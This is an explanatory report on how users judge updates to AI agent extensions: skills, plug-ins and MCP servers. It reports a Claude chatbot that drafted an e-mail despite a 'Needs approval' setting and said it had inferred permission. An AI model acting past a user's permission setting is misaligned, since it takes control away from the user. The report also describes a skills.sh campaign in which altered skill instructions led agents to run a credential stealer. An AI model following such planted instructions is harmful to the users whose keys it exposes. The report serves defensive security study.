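# How users evaluate updates to third-party AI agent extensions

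## What is an agent extension, and what can an update change?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can open files, run commands and use online services on a person's behalf, as well as produce text. An agent extension is an add-on, usually by an author the user has never met, that gives an agent new instructions, tools or connections. People install extensions for much the same reasons they install phone apps or browser add-ons. As with apps, authors keep changing extensions after people install them, so a person who approved an extension in March may be running something rather different in June. When an update arrives, the user has to judge whether the changed extension still deserves the trust they gave the old one. How well they can judge this depends first on which parts of an extension can change.

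### Skills, plug-ins and MCP servers

A skill is the simplest kind of extension. It is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, with instructions in ordinary language. The folder sometimes also holds scripts (small programs), reference documents and templates. A person who often fills in PDF forms might install a skill whose SKILL.md explains which program to run on the form and where to put the result. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Writing a skill takes no programming, which probably helps explain why there are so many. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* counts more than a million on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel.

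An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Each tool is a single operation the model can request, such as searching a calendar or creating an invoice. The server may run on the user's computer or on its operator's machines. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the standard's July revision, reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits.

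A plug-in is a package that can bundle several of these things for one agent product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plug-in can contain skills and MCP servers. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* also lists "hooks", which are actions the product triggers at set moments, such as the start of a session, and "monitors", which are commands that run in the background and pass their output to the model.

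These extensions mostly run with the user's permissions. Red Hat, a software company, explains in a March 2026 introduction to skills that a script in a skill often has the same rights as the person who started the agent, so it can open whatever that person can, including saved passwords and access keys. An MCP server on the user's machine may have the same access. A remote server has only what the agent sends it and any account access the user grants.

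Some products run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and connections it can reach. But Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API and with full local rights under Claude Code, which now offers isolation as an option. So nobody can tell what a skill is able to do from the skill alone.

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, were an earlier design for agent extensions. They ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations in a published list, and were reviewed before publication. They attracted few developers and users, partly because they required programming skill and could not express longer procedures. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

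### Four layers that an update can touch

The four layers below divide an extension by who reads each part. Not every extension has all four, and they overlap a little (a tool's description is also a kind of instruction), but an update can change each one separately.

| Layer | What an update can alter | Who reads it | New version number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared permissions | The tools or access that the author lists | The user, if the product shows them; in some products, the software | Not necessarily; a skill needs no version number |
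| Tool definitions | A tool's name, description and arguments | Mainly the model | None for the tool; the server may get one |
| Instruction text | Any sentence in SKILL.md or in the files it points to | The model; the user, if they open the file | Only if the author or the product assigns one |
| Code and remote content | Scripts, the packages they download, the web pages they fetch | The computer runs the code; the model reads the output and any fetched text | As above for scripts; none for remote content |

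Declared permissions are the closest equivalent to the permissions list a phone shows for an app, but skills declare little. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires a name and a description. Its optional, experimental allowed-tools field lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". The programmer Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and cited this field as one example.

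It is unclear how the field works. The specification's wording suggests that listing a tool lets the agent use it without asking, whereas Red Hat describes the field as a limit on the tools available to the agent. An update that adds a tool to the field could therefore remove a permission prompt or give the agent access to another tool. In some products it does neither. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it. A user who compares the old and new versions of the field can see what the author changed, but can't reliably tell what the agent may now do.

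A tool definition consists of the tool's name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts and the values each may take. For example, a weather tool's schema changes if the tool used to take only a city and now also takes a street address. This is a capability change, a change in what an extension can do. Other examples are a new tool, a new file path or a new network host (a named computer or service on the internet that the extension can send data to).

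The Model Context Protocol allows a server's set of tools to change over time and recommends that servers supporting change notices send them to connected software that has asked for them. Tool definitions have no version field, but the official MCP registry requires a version string for each server (Vaughan, 2026, *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility*). An analysis of the registry's 20,359 servers on the analyst's blog API Evangelist (2026) found that 96.9% of the version strings had the recommended form and that 59.5% of the servers had been published exactly once. The count does not show whether those servers never changed or whether their operators may have changed the tools without publishing a new record.

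Agents load a skill's instructions in stages. At startup, the model receives the name and description of every installed skill. The agent loads the rest of SKILL.md when the model selects the skill as relevant to a task, and loads other files only when the instructions refer to them. The specification recommends keeping SKILL.md under 500 lines and moving detail into those other files. This reduces the amount of text the model has to process, but a careful user would have to read more files. A skill's optional metadata may include a version number, but the author doesn't have to change it when the text changes.

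Plug-ins for Claude Code have firmer versioning rules. If the author sets a version number, users normally receive changes only when the author raises it. If the author sets none and keeps the plug-in in a public code repository, Claude Code uses the identifier of the latest saved change, so any edit counts as a new version. In both cases, users can tell from the version that something changed, but learn little about what. Anthropic recommends semantic versioning, where the first part of the number rises for changes that break existing uses, the second for new features and the third for bug fixes. Because this system classifies changes by compatibility, an author could raise only the third part for a reworded instruction that sends files somewhere new but breaks nothing.

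Code is different again, because the model normally doesn't receive it. When the agent runs a script as part of a skill, the model gets only the output. A user could open the file but would need some programming knowledge to understand it. Scripts also often download other people's packages, and if the script's author hasn't fixed the version, the next run may download a newer one.

Instructions can also point to a web page that its owner later rewrites. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. The behaviour of such an extension can change without an update, while the files on the user's disk and the version number stay the same.

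### Why instruction text is unlike documentation

An agent works from the text in a skill's SKILL.md file, so editing a sentence there can change what the agent does. The file looks like a manual to a person, but editing an ordinary program's manual doesn't change how the program runs.

Suppose a skill for expense reports contains the sentence "Save the finished report in the project folder", and the author changes it to "Save the finished report in the project folder and e-mail a copy to the address below". If the agent could already send e-mail, the update needs no new tool, argument or script, and the declared permissions stay the same. But the agent now e-mails the user's expense reports to an address that could belong to the accounts department or to a stranger.

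Li and colleagues express this in set notation. Let *A* be the set of all actions available to the agent and *D* the set of actions the skill declares, so that *D* ⊆ *A*. The specification does not require *D* to be complete or the product to restrict the skill to *D*. The skill can therefore also use the undeclared actions, *A* \ *D*. Editing a sentence in the skill can change the agent's behaviour to anything within *A* without changing *D*. If a product confines the agent, *A* is smaller, which limits the damage but does not make *D* more informative.

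Tool descriptions work similarly, since the model chooses between tools partly based on how their authors describe them. A new description can lead the model to call a tool more often, or for a different purpose, even if the tool's code hasn't changed.

A person who reads the new sentence knows what the author has asked for but can only estimate what the agent will do, because models differ in how they handle an instruction that conflicts with the user's request. Even a small edit can redirect an agent. Li and colleagues cite work by Schmotz and colleagues in which three lines of text were enough.

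### One approval, attached to a name

Users normally consent to a skill when they install it. They see a name and a description, and perhaps read SKILL.md as it stands that day, before accepting. Under the skills framework, as Li and colleagues describe it, this one approval covers every later session and every action the skill may direct. It also attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its content, so it still applies after the original author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, changes that content.

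How a change reaches the user depends on the type of extension. An installed skill is a folder of plain files that doesn't change until the user or an automatic updater fetches a newer copy. An MCP server that runs on its operator's machines can change for all its users at once, with nothing to install.

The specification allows products to add their own checks, and they do so to different degrees. A product can require re-approval, asking the user again after something they approved has changed. It can use pinning, which keeps to the exact approved version and treats any difference as a change. It can also use run-time approval, asking the user about a single action just before the agent takes it. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but lets each product decide how to ask. In the expense-report example, a prompt before each e-mail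 would give the user a second chance to notice the new address, even if nobody had mentioned the update.

If a product does prompt users about the update itself, its designers must choose what to show. Capability disclosure shows a short list of capability changes. Full-text disclosure shows either the whole instruction text or every changed line.

### The skills.sh campaign of July 2026

In August 2026, Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, described a case in which a skill's content became malicious while its name stayed the same. According to *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, on July 2 someone set up a look-alike of the organisation behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the whole project, including its skills. The copies appeared on skills.sh by July 5, when their text still matched the harmless originals and one already showed 2,264 installs.

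On July 6 the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the same repository but did not change the skills. On July 11 the skills' documents changed, with new instructions that led agents to run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful instructions were in a separate setup guide, which the agent opened only when it needed to install or start the tool.

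The skills were on the registry's trending list that same day and again later in the month. After Zenity Labs reported them, Vercel and Microsoft, which owns the code-hosting site GitHub, took them down within twelve hours. Users had to remove the copies on their own machines by hand.

By August 2, the install counter for the whole family of skills had passed 1.7 million. That total counts installs, not victims. It combines several related skills, can count the same person many times, and includes installs from when the text was still clean. Zenity Labs says it does not know how many people the campaign affected. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that the company sells security products for agents, although the removals by Vercel and Microsoft are some confirmation that the problem was real.

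Most of the 1.7 million installs probably came after the attackers changed the skill documents, although the usual account is that they waited for downloads to accumulate first. The change came only six days after the first recorded installs, and on that day the trending list showed about 46,600 installs across six skills. For later users, the skill was already malicious when they first installed it, and the install count made it look established. Asking users at update time could have protected only the unknown number who had an earlier, clean copy and then fetched the new one.

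Malicious skills are also a small minority. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that the security company ESET scanned nearly 900,000 skills and classed just over 3,000 as malicious. That is about one in 300, compared with about one in 100 in March, when the scan covered only 60,000. ESET counted skills, not updates, so the share of harmful updates could be higher or lower. Still, most of the changes a user has to judge probably come from authors trying to fix or improve something.

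## What do current products show when an extension changes?

Users depend on the product that runs their agent to tell them when an extension changes, and current products show them very little. In the cases with good evidence, the product starts using the new version without asking the user, sometimes with a one-line message that names the extension but doesn't describe the change. This is easiest to follow with an MCP server, because the Model Context Protocol specifies the messages between the server and the user's product.

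### From the server's notice to the model

The protocol's word for the product on the user's side is "client". Claude Code is a client, and so is the agent mode of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Take the weather tool from earlier, which used to accept only a city and now also accepts a street address. Under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, the new definition reaches the model like this:

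1. The client opens a long-lived connection to the server and requests notices about changed tools.
2. The operator changes the tool, and the server sends a notice, `notifications/tools/list_changed`.
3. The client requests the tool list again, and the server returns the current definitions.
4. The client gives the new definitions to the model.
5. When the user wants a forecast, the model picks the tool and fills in its arguments, which can now include the street address. The client sends the call to the server.

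The example notice in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) contains little more than its own name. It doesn't list which tools changed or describe how they changed. To identify the changes, a client has to keep the old definitions and compare them with the new ones.

Some clients never receive the notice, because a server may not send any type of notice that the client hasn't requested (Model Context Protocol, *Subscriptions*, 2026). These clients still get the new definition eventually. Since July, every tool list must include a suggested lifetime (Model Context Protocol, list of changes, 2026), which is five minutes in the specification's example. After that, the client has a reason to fetch a fresh copy. So the absence of a notice is poor evidence that a server's tools have stayed the same.

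Tools can also change during a conversation, often for routine reasons. Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Python developer kit gives an example in which the model calls a tool that adds another tool for writing reports. *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user signs in, and servers that add tools for a particular programming framework once they detect it in the project. A client that asked about every change to the tool list would interrupt the user in all of these cases.

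The natural time to ask the user about an update is after the client fetches the new tool list and before the model receives it. The client can hold the tool back until the user answers and, if it kept a copy of the old definition, show the user what changed.

Run-time approval comes later, just before the call in step 5. The protocol recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it, partly to prevent data leaks. A user may well notice their street address in this prompt. But they would not learn that the tool didn't use an address last week unless the client had also compared the tool's old and new definitions and marked it as changed.

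The Model Context Protocol does not require clients to show users when an extension changes. It recommends that clients make clear which tools the model can use, signal when the model uses one, and ask users to confirm operations. A client could follow all three recommendations and still replace a tool's definition without telling the user, because its display would list the same tool names as before.

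If a client prompts the user about a change, its developers must also choose which parts of the definition to display. A definition can contain a title and icons meant for people, alongside the description and input schema that go to the model, and an approval screen may not show all the text the model reads. Definitions can also carry annotations, such as a label marking a tool as read-only. Under the protocol, clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, because the server's author writes them. A "read-only" label in a prompt after an update is therefore the author's claim about the new version.

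### The survey of September 2026

The most direct evidence on what clients do comes from *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference. *SchemaCaps* surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners on September 30, 2026, to find out what happens when a tool's input schema widens after a user has approved the tool, meaning that the tool starts to accept arguments or values it used to reject.

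The test used a server with a tool for reading files. In the middle of a session, the server removed a restriction that confined the tool to a sandbox and added an argument called `webhookUrl`, a web address that can receive data. The tool's name and description stayed the same. The server then sent the list-change notice, and the client fetched the new list and called the tool with a value that only the new schema allowed. If the client made this call without asking the user for approval, the approval of the old tool in effect covered the new one.

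Ameur and colleagues ran this test on four of the eight products. They read the source code for VS Code and relied on documentation for Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor.

Three of the four products tested are developer kits for building clients. The official MCP kits for TypeScript (version 1.31.0) and Python (2.2.0 and 1.27.0) both sent the widened call. Each reports a changed list only if the programmer has written code to handle the notification. Vercel's AI SDK (version 7.0.123) also gave no notice by default, but its `detectToolDrift` option reports when a tool has changed. The programmer has to switch this on and then decide whether to tell the user.

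The fourth was mcp-scan, a security scanner that now belongs to Snyk. Version 0.4.2 stored a short code, or fingerprint, computed from each tool's description and warned when the fingerprint changed. The test did not change the description, so the scanner gave no warning about an argument that could send files to a stranger. It would have given a warning if someone had corrected a spelling mistake in the description. Snyk removed the fingerprint check in version 0.4.6.

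VS Code derives a tool's identifier from its name and stores the user's approvals under that identifier, so an approval survives any change that keeps the same name. According to its documentation, Claude Code fetches the new list of tools and matches permission rules to tool names, which would have the same effect. Claude Desktop and Cursor also have tool approvals, but Ameur and colleagues could not determine what happens to an approval when the tool changes, because the documentation they consulted did not cover this case.

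None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked the user to approve the widened tool again. For the other two, no description of a request for renewed approval was found.

"None of eight" is weaker evidence about everyday use than it sounds. Ordinary users never see a developer kit, and a company that builds its product on one can add a question of its own. The survey includes four applications that people use directly, but the researchers ran none of them. The VS Code result is fairly solid because the code is open to inspection. The Claude Code result could be wrong if the product does something its documentation leaves out, as Ameur and colleagues note. It seems safe to conclude that the common developer kits contain no such question by default, and the applications probably don't add one.

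The survey also covers only one kind of change. Clients might handle a tool with a new name differently, because an approval stored under the old name would not apply to it. A client that asks before using unfamiliar tools would ask about the new one, but only because of its name. An extension author could avoid that prompt by adding the new function to an existing tool.

Asking users to approve a changed extension is not technically difficult. Ameur and colleagues point out that browsers disable an extension when an update adds a permission, and they propose a rule for deciding when a changed tool needs fresh approval.

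### Updates in Claude Code

Claude Code has the most detailed public documentation on this point, and its treatment of MCP servers differs from its treatment of plug-ins.

According to the November 20, 2026 version of Anthropic's reference, Claude Code fetches an updated tool list when an MCP server notifies it of a change during a session, so the user doesn't have to reconnect. If the fetch fails, the old tools stay in place until a later attempt succeeds. The passage on these changes doesn't mention asking the user about them or initially disabling new tools.

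Changes can reach users at irregular times. On the newer of its two connection systems, Claude Code keeps a stream open for change notices and reopens it when it closes. But after five reopenings in an hour, it waits about six hours before trying again, and until then the user keeps the tools Claude Code last fetched. Two colleagues with the same server could therefore have different versions of a tool on the same afternoon without having chosen them.

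Users can open the `/mcp` panel, which shows the number of tools next to each connected server. This count changes when a server adds a tool, but not when it adds an argument to an existing tool, as the server in the survey's test did.

Claude Code does require approval earlier, when a project's own configuration file names an MCP server. The server remains at "Pending approval" until the user reviews it, and a project downloaded from the internet cannot approve its own servers. This protects people who open a stranger's project. However, the approval is for the server, and its tools can change afterwards.

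Plug-ins get a fuller introduction. Before installation, the user can open a details pane that lists the commands, skills, hooks, MCP servers and other components the plug-in will add. Anthropic's release notes show that a list of this kind reached the browsing screens in May 2026. The pane lists components and not the text inside them, and for some plug-ins from custom marketplaces it says only that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. (A marketplace here is a catalogue of plug-ins, which anyone can publish.)

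When the plug-in later changes, the user sees much less. According to the November 24, 2026 version of Anthropic's plug-in guide, after a session starts, Claude Code refreshes the marketplaces that have automatic updates switched on and replaces the copies of their plug-ins on the user's disk. The running session keeps the version it has already loaded. Claude Code then shows a message with the words "Plugin updated", the plug-in's name, and the command that applies the update immediately.

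The user can't refuse the update, though that message can look like a request for permission. If they ignore it, they get the new version anyway at the start of the next session. Suppose the expense-report skill from the previous section came in a plug-in like this, and its author added the sentence about e-mailing a copy. The user would see that the plug-in had been updated, and whether or not they ran the command, their agent would have the new instruction by the next session. To find the added sentence, they would have to open the files on disk and compare them with an older copy, if they had kept one.

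Automatic updates are on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and for marketplaces that the user adds from their claude.ai account. They are off by default for all others, including Anthropic's community marketplace and those run by third parties. This is probably a sensible division, since a stranger's plug-in doesn't change until the user decides to update it, but it also delays security fixes to that plug-in.

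Users who update manually choose when to update, but have little information to base that choice on. They can update a single plug-in, or refresh a marketplace and update everything they installed from it at once. Claude Code excludes a few plug-ins from the bulk update, such as those that install by running a command specified by the marketplace, and users have to update these individually. At installation, Claude Code shows that command and runs it only after the user accepts it. This is one of the few places where users see the exact text of something an extension will do.

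Some inspection is possible after an update, though it takes effort:

- `claude plugin list` prints each plug-in's version.
- `claude plugin details` prints how much text each skill or agent in the plug-in adds, measured in tokens, the units in which a model processes text. A much longer skill would stand out. A changed e-mail address would not.
- `claude mcp get` prints almost nothing about a local server that arrived in a plug-in. Anthropic hides the start-up command's arguments and the settings because they may contain passwords, so the user has to find the plug-in's configuration file and read it there.

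Plug-ins can also arrive through the user's claude.ai account. Claude Code synchronises these in the background at start-up. If one arrives, changes or disappears during an interactive session, Claude Code shows the message "Plugins changed", followed by the reload command. The message is the same for all three events and doesn't include the plug-in's name.

Organisations can switch plug-ins on for their members and prevent members from switching some of them off. The guide doesn't describe a step where an administrator reviews a new version before members receive it. An organisation could still review updates itself, for example by hosting its own marketplace and checking each change before publishing it there.

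### What users can inspect and take back

When an update installs without asking the user, the permissions they set earlier remain in place. These help only if the agent respects them and the user can withdraw them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined both conditions in five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent for office work), ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode, and OpenAI's Codex. They did not test changes to extensions, so their results bear on updates only indirectly.

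They used each agent as a customer would. In late May and early June 2026, they set up new accounts, gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, and assigned tasks such as writing and sending an e-mail. They repeated the tasks under each permission setting, then withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest. It asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or approve actions in advance. If a connected app changed, a ChatGPT user would presumably still get a prompt before the next such action, whatever the reason for the action.

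The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Even with "Needs approval" selected, it created an e-mail draft without asking. A browser log showed that the request was marked as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

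A draft does much less harm than a sent message, and the user had requested an e-mail. Anthropic may also have changed the behaviour since. Still, the finding weakens the case for relying on run-time prompts to catch hidden changes in an update. If a model decides when a prompt is needed and also reads an extension's new instructions, those instructions might affect its decision. Michael and Roesner didn't test this.

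Codex also asked the user by default. A separate setting, initially off, let a language model review actions in the user's place. Users could see this setting and switch it off at any time, but it applied to every tool in the session. A user therefore could not leave trusted tools to the model while still personally reviewing the actions of one that had recently changed.

ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without asking permission, although chat mode needed permission to do the same.

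Withdrawing a permission was hardest in Claude Cowork. Once a user had allowed a session to read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to take the permission back within the app. A new session started without it, but the old session stayed in the history and still had access when they reopened it, even though an on-screen warning suggested otherwise. As far as they could tell, the only ways to remove the permission permanently were to use the operating system's controls, if it had any, or to uninstall the app. Someone who learned that an extension had turned malicious would have to remember not to reopen any earlier session with access to sensitive files.

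Most of the five commercial products let users change permissions later, but only six of the 21 academic and open-source designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly did.

The table lists the applications a user is likely to encounter. Ordinary prompts before an action don't count as re-approval here. Neither Ameur and colleagues nor Michael and Roesner covered Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

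| Product | Trigger for re-approval | Information shown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, MCP servers | None described; permission rules match tool names | Number of tools per server, if the user opens the panel | Documentation: Ameur and colleagues (version 2.1.285, September 2026); Anthropic (November 2026) |
| Claude Code, plug-ins with automatic updates | None described | Plug-in's name and a command to load the new version | Documentation: Anthropic (November 2026) |
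| Claude Code, plug-ins without automatic updates | None described; the user starts the update | Version number, in the plug-in list | Documentation: Anthropic (November 2026) |
| Claude Code, plug-ins from a claude.ai account | None described | "Plugins changed", without names | Documentation: Anthropic (November 2026) |
| VS Code 1.139.1, agent mode | None for a widened tool; approvals follow the tool's name | Nothing about the change | Source code: Ameur and colleagues (September 2026) |
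| Cursor 3.22 | Undetermined; list of allowed tools by name | Undetermined | Documentation: Ameur and colleagues (September 2026) |
| Claude Desktop 2.16120.0 | Undetermined; approval for each tool | Undetermined | Documentation: Ameur and colleagues (September 2026) |
| Claude chatbot | Updates not tested; "Needs approval" did not always produce a prompt | Updates not tested | Walkthrough: Michael and Roesner (May to July 2026) |
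| Claude Cowork | Updates not tested; folder access stays with the old session | Updates not tested | Walkthrough: Michael and Roesner (May and June 2026) |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Updates not tested; prompt before every action under a permission | Updates not tested | Walkthrough: Michael and Roesner (May and June 2026) |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Updates not tested; no permission settings for the remote browser | Updates not tested | Walkthrough: Michael and Roesner (May and June 2026) |
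| Codex | Updates not tested; prompts by default, with optional review by a model | Updates not tested | Walkthrough: Michael and Roesner (May and June 2026) |

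## How much would a user have to read, and what would it reveal?

Under full-text disclosure, users would read either the whole instruction text of each update or only the changed lines. How practical each option is depends on how often extensions change, how long their texts are, and whether readers can predict from the text what the agent will do. Most of the evidence concerns skills, because their text is public and easy to measure.

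### How often skills change

In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 84,200 skills and 750,898 commits (saved sets of changes to a project's files) from GitHub. They searched projects with more than three stars (GitHub's "likes") and more than three uploads between September 2025 and April 2026. From 296,051 possible skill files, they kept those with more than three commits, ignoring commits that only corrected typing errors or spacing.

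Skills in this collection have about nine commits on average, but 58.5% changed fewer than five times after their creation. The selection rule requires about three changes after creation, so these skills presumably changed three or four times each. Only 4% of skills changed more than 20 times. Of those, 86.9% came with extra documents, scripts or files tied to a particular project, so their authors had more to keep up to date.

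The selection rule also excludes skills that rarely change. Over a third of the skills that Huang and colleagues first collected had fewer than two usable commits. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 7,959 SKILL.md files from a collection gathered mostly through a skill registry, and found more than one version for 40% of them. The true share may be higher, because they counted a file as unchanged if they couldn't download its project in time, but many installed skills probably never change.

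When skills do change, they change in bursts. In the GitHub collection, 83.1% of the gaps between changes lasted a week or less, and only 6.0% lasted more than a month. This doesn't mean that skills change every week. If an author edits a skill four times on a Tuesday and once more six weeks later, three of the four gaps are shorter than a week. In this example, a user who checks for updates once a month would find at most two new versions.

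Commits also differ from the releases that users are asked to approve. Authors commit unfinished work, and one update can deliver a dozen commits. In Claude Code, every commit to a plug-in without a version number counts as a new version. But Anthropic's community marketplace ties nearly every plug-in to one commit, and Claude Code installs only that commit, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users of that marketplace would receive a change only after someone updates the catalogue entry.

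The best figures for plug-ins come from Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026). *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* studied 1,926 GitHub projects that host Claude Code marketplaces and have at least ten stars. The median project had 13 commits that touched a plug-in, and only 6.0% of projects had just one. These are again counts of commits, and some projects contain several plug-ins.

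One plug-in can also contain a lot of text. The most varied one that Hereiz and colleagues describe had 56 commands and 11 agent definitions, as well as skills and hooks. Commands and agent definitions are mostly instruction text too. A user who approves an update to such a plug-in may be approving changes to dozens of files.

### Which parts change

Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the edits to 5,628 of their skills, each of which had more than ten commits and came from a project with more than 40 stars. They used a language model to sort the changes by the part of the skill affected. Changes to workflow, the steps the agent should follow, made up 40.0% of these component changes. Workflow, knowledge (background guidance, including separate reference documents) and metadata (such as the skill's name, its description and when to use it) together made up 86.0%.

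Most edits to these skills change the instructions, and only about 14% concern scripts, data files and other material. One reason is that only 14.6% of skills in the full collection had scripts to edit.

The 86.0% figure is a limited guide to what a user would see. It describes about 7% of the collection, the most visible and heavily edited part. It also counts components, so a commit that changes one word of a workflow counts as much as one that rewrites the whole workflow. The model's sorting seems fairly reliable, since it agreed with human labels about 91% of the time in a check on 27 skills.

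Wang and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and found that 55.0% of the revisions added or removed a numbered step, a conditional rule or a "must" or "never", while 14% changed only ordinary prose. The true share of rule changes is probably higher, because a hand check found that the sorting program had missed most "must", "never" and conditional lines. A user who accepts a text update without reading it is therefore usually accepting a change in what the agent is told to do.

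Most of these changes look benign. Huang and colleagues classed half of the component changes as improvements to something that already worked. In one example, the author of a skill for a development tool added a procedure for checking that updates had taken effect.

A user who reads only the instruction text can miss part of a change. Hereiz and colleagues found that scripts and instruction files inside skills often change in the same commit, and that 78% of these joint changes were functionally linked. For example, an author might rename an option in a script and then correct the sentence that tells the agent how to use it. The user would see the small correction but not the more important change in the script.

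### Reading time for ten extensions

The time a user would need each month follows from a simple formula:

*T* = *w* × *u* × *n* ÷ *r*

Here *T* is reading time in minutes per month, *w* is words to read per update, *u* is updates per extension per month, *n* is the number of installed extensions, and *r* is reading speed in words per minute. Published data exist for *w* and *r*, but *u* and *n* have to be assumed.

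Wang and colleagues report a mean of 1,029 words for the latest version of a skill, so 1,000 is a convenient value for *w*. Most other studies measure length in tokens. In *Agent Skills*, Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) found a mean of 1,895 tokens and a median of 1,414 across 40,285 skills on skills.sh. The two means suggest about half a word per token, which is plausible for text full of commands and file names. The median skill would then have around 750 words.

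Skills in two other collections are similar in length. Software-engineering skills in *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) average 2,078 tokens, and *SkillRet* (2026) reports a median of 1,583, including the name and description. The longest skill in the skills.sh collection has 116,239 tokens, but about 95% of skills are near or below 5,000, the intended maximum according to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026).

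*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies totalling 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. People reading in a second language were slower.

One update per extension per month is a rough guess for *u*. The 84,200 GitHub skills averaged about eight changes after creation in under eight months, but those were the busier skills, and an update can combine several commits. Ten extensions is purely an assumption.

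With these values, reading the whole text of every update takes 1,000 × 1 × 10 ÷ 238, or about 42 minutes a month.

The nearest published figures for changed lines alone come from *Agent READMEs* (2025), which studied a different kind of file, such as CLAUDE.md. Programmers use these files to give standing instructions to an agent working on their own project. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, and the median deletion was under 15. If updates to a skill are about as large, the user would have roughly 72 words to read per update, and ten updates would take about three minutes.

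The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Each case uses 1,000 words for the whole text and 72 for the changed lines.

| Case | Extensions | Updates per extension per month | Words per minute | Whole text | Changed lines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | 0.5 | 300 | 8 minutes a month | Under 1 minute |
| Middle | 10 | 1 | 238 | 42 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Heavy | 20 | 4 | 175 | 7 hours 37 minutes | 33 minutes |

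The times for the whole text cover only SKILL.md. *SkillsBench* (2026) measured 767,425 skills and found a median size of 4.8 kilobytes for SKILL.md and 7.2 kilobytes for all of a skill's files together. Reading everything would take perhaps 50% longer, or about an hour a month in the middle case, though some of that material is code. About 60% of the skills consist of a single file, so for those SKILL.md is the whole text, apart from anything it tells the agent to fetch.

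The three-minute estimate is probably too low because it uses the median update, while a monthly total also includes the occasional large rewrite. Wang and colleagues counted 143,196 added lines between the first and last versions of their 2,608 skills, or about 55 per skill. Someone who skipped the versions in between would have to read all of a skill's added lines at once.

Changed lines can also be hard to understand on their own. Suppose a May update to the expense-report skill adds an e-mail address under "Contacts", and a June update adds an instruction to send a copy of each report "to the contact above". Neither change looks alarming by itself, and the view of the June changes might not show the address. The user would need to read some of the surrounding text to understand the June change, which takes more time.

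Brysbaert's average reading speed may also be too fast for this material. *Agent READMEs* reports that Claude Code's instruction files have a median Flesch score of 42.39, which counts as "difficult". Flesch scores are based on the length of words and sentences, and higher scores mean easier text. GitHub's instruction files for automated workflows score 38.8 in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026).

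These scores are a crude measure here. In *Agent READMEs*, a person labelled 100 files as easy, normal or hard, and the labels agreed only weakly with the scores. Short commands can make a file look easy. The technical terms that lower its score may be familiar to a programmer, but a lay reader would probably have to look them up.

### What a reader can learn from the text

Even a user who reads everything learns only what the author wrote down, which is sometimes very little. *SkillReducer* (2026) found that 26.4% of 55,315 public skills had no description, although the specification requires one.

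Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, looked for more specific help in 878 cybersecurity skills from five GitHub sources. He searched each SKILL.md for four kinds of cue that could help a person form an accurate expectation of the skill:

- The inputs, tools or other materials the skill relies on appeared in 92.1% of the files.
- The kind of result the skill produces appeared in 63.0%.
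- The limits of what the skill covers appeared in 51.4%.
- An example, such as a sample task or an expected output, appeared in 19.0%.

Only 20 of the 878 skills, or 2.3%, had all four.

An example with a sample input and its expected output would be especially useful when an update arrives, because the user can run the same task before and after the update and compare the results. Without an example, users have to invent a test, and they may not know what a correct result looks like.

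Wen illustrated the difference with six skills for detecting suspicious network traffic. He prepared small artificial log files and checked whether SKILL.md alone gave enough information to set up a first test. For one skill, the file showed an expected output and left out nothing important. The other five skills worked, but each file omitted something that a user would have to find in the code, such as the names of the output fields or the exact command to run. A programmer could find these details fairly quickly, but most other users would be stuck.

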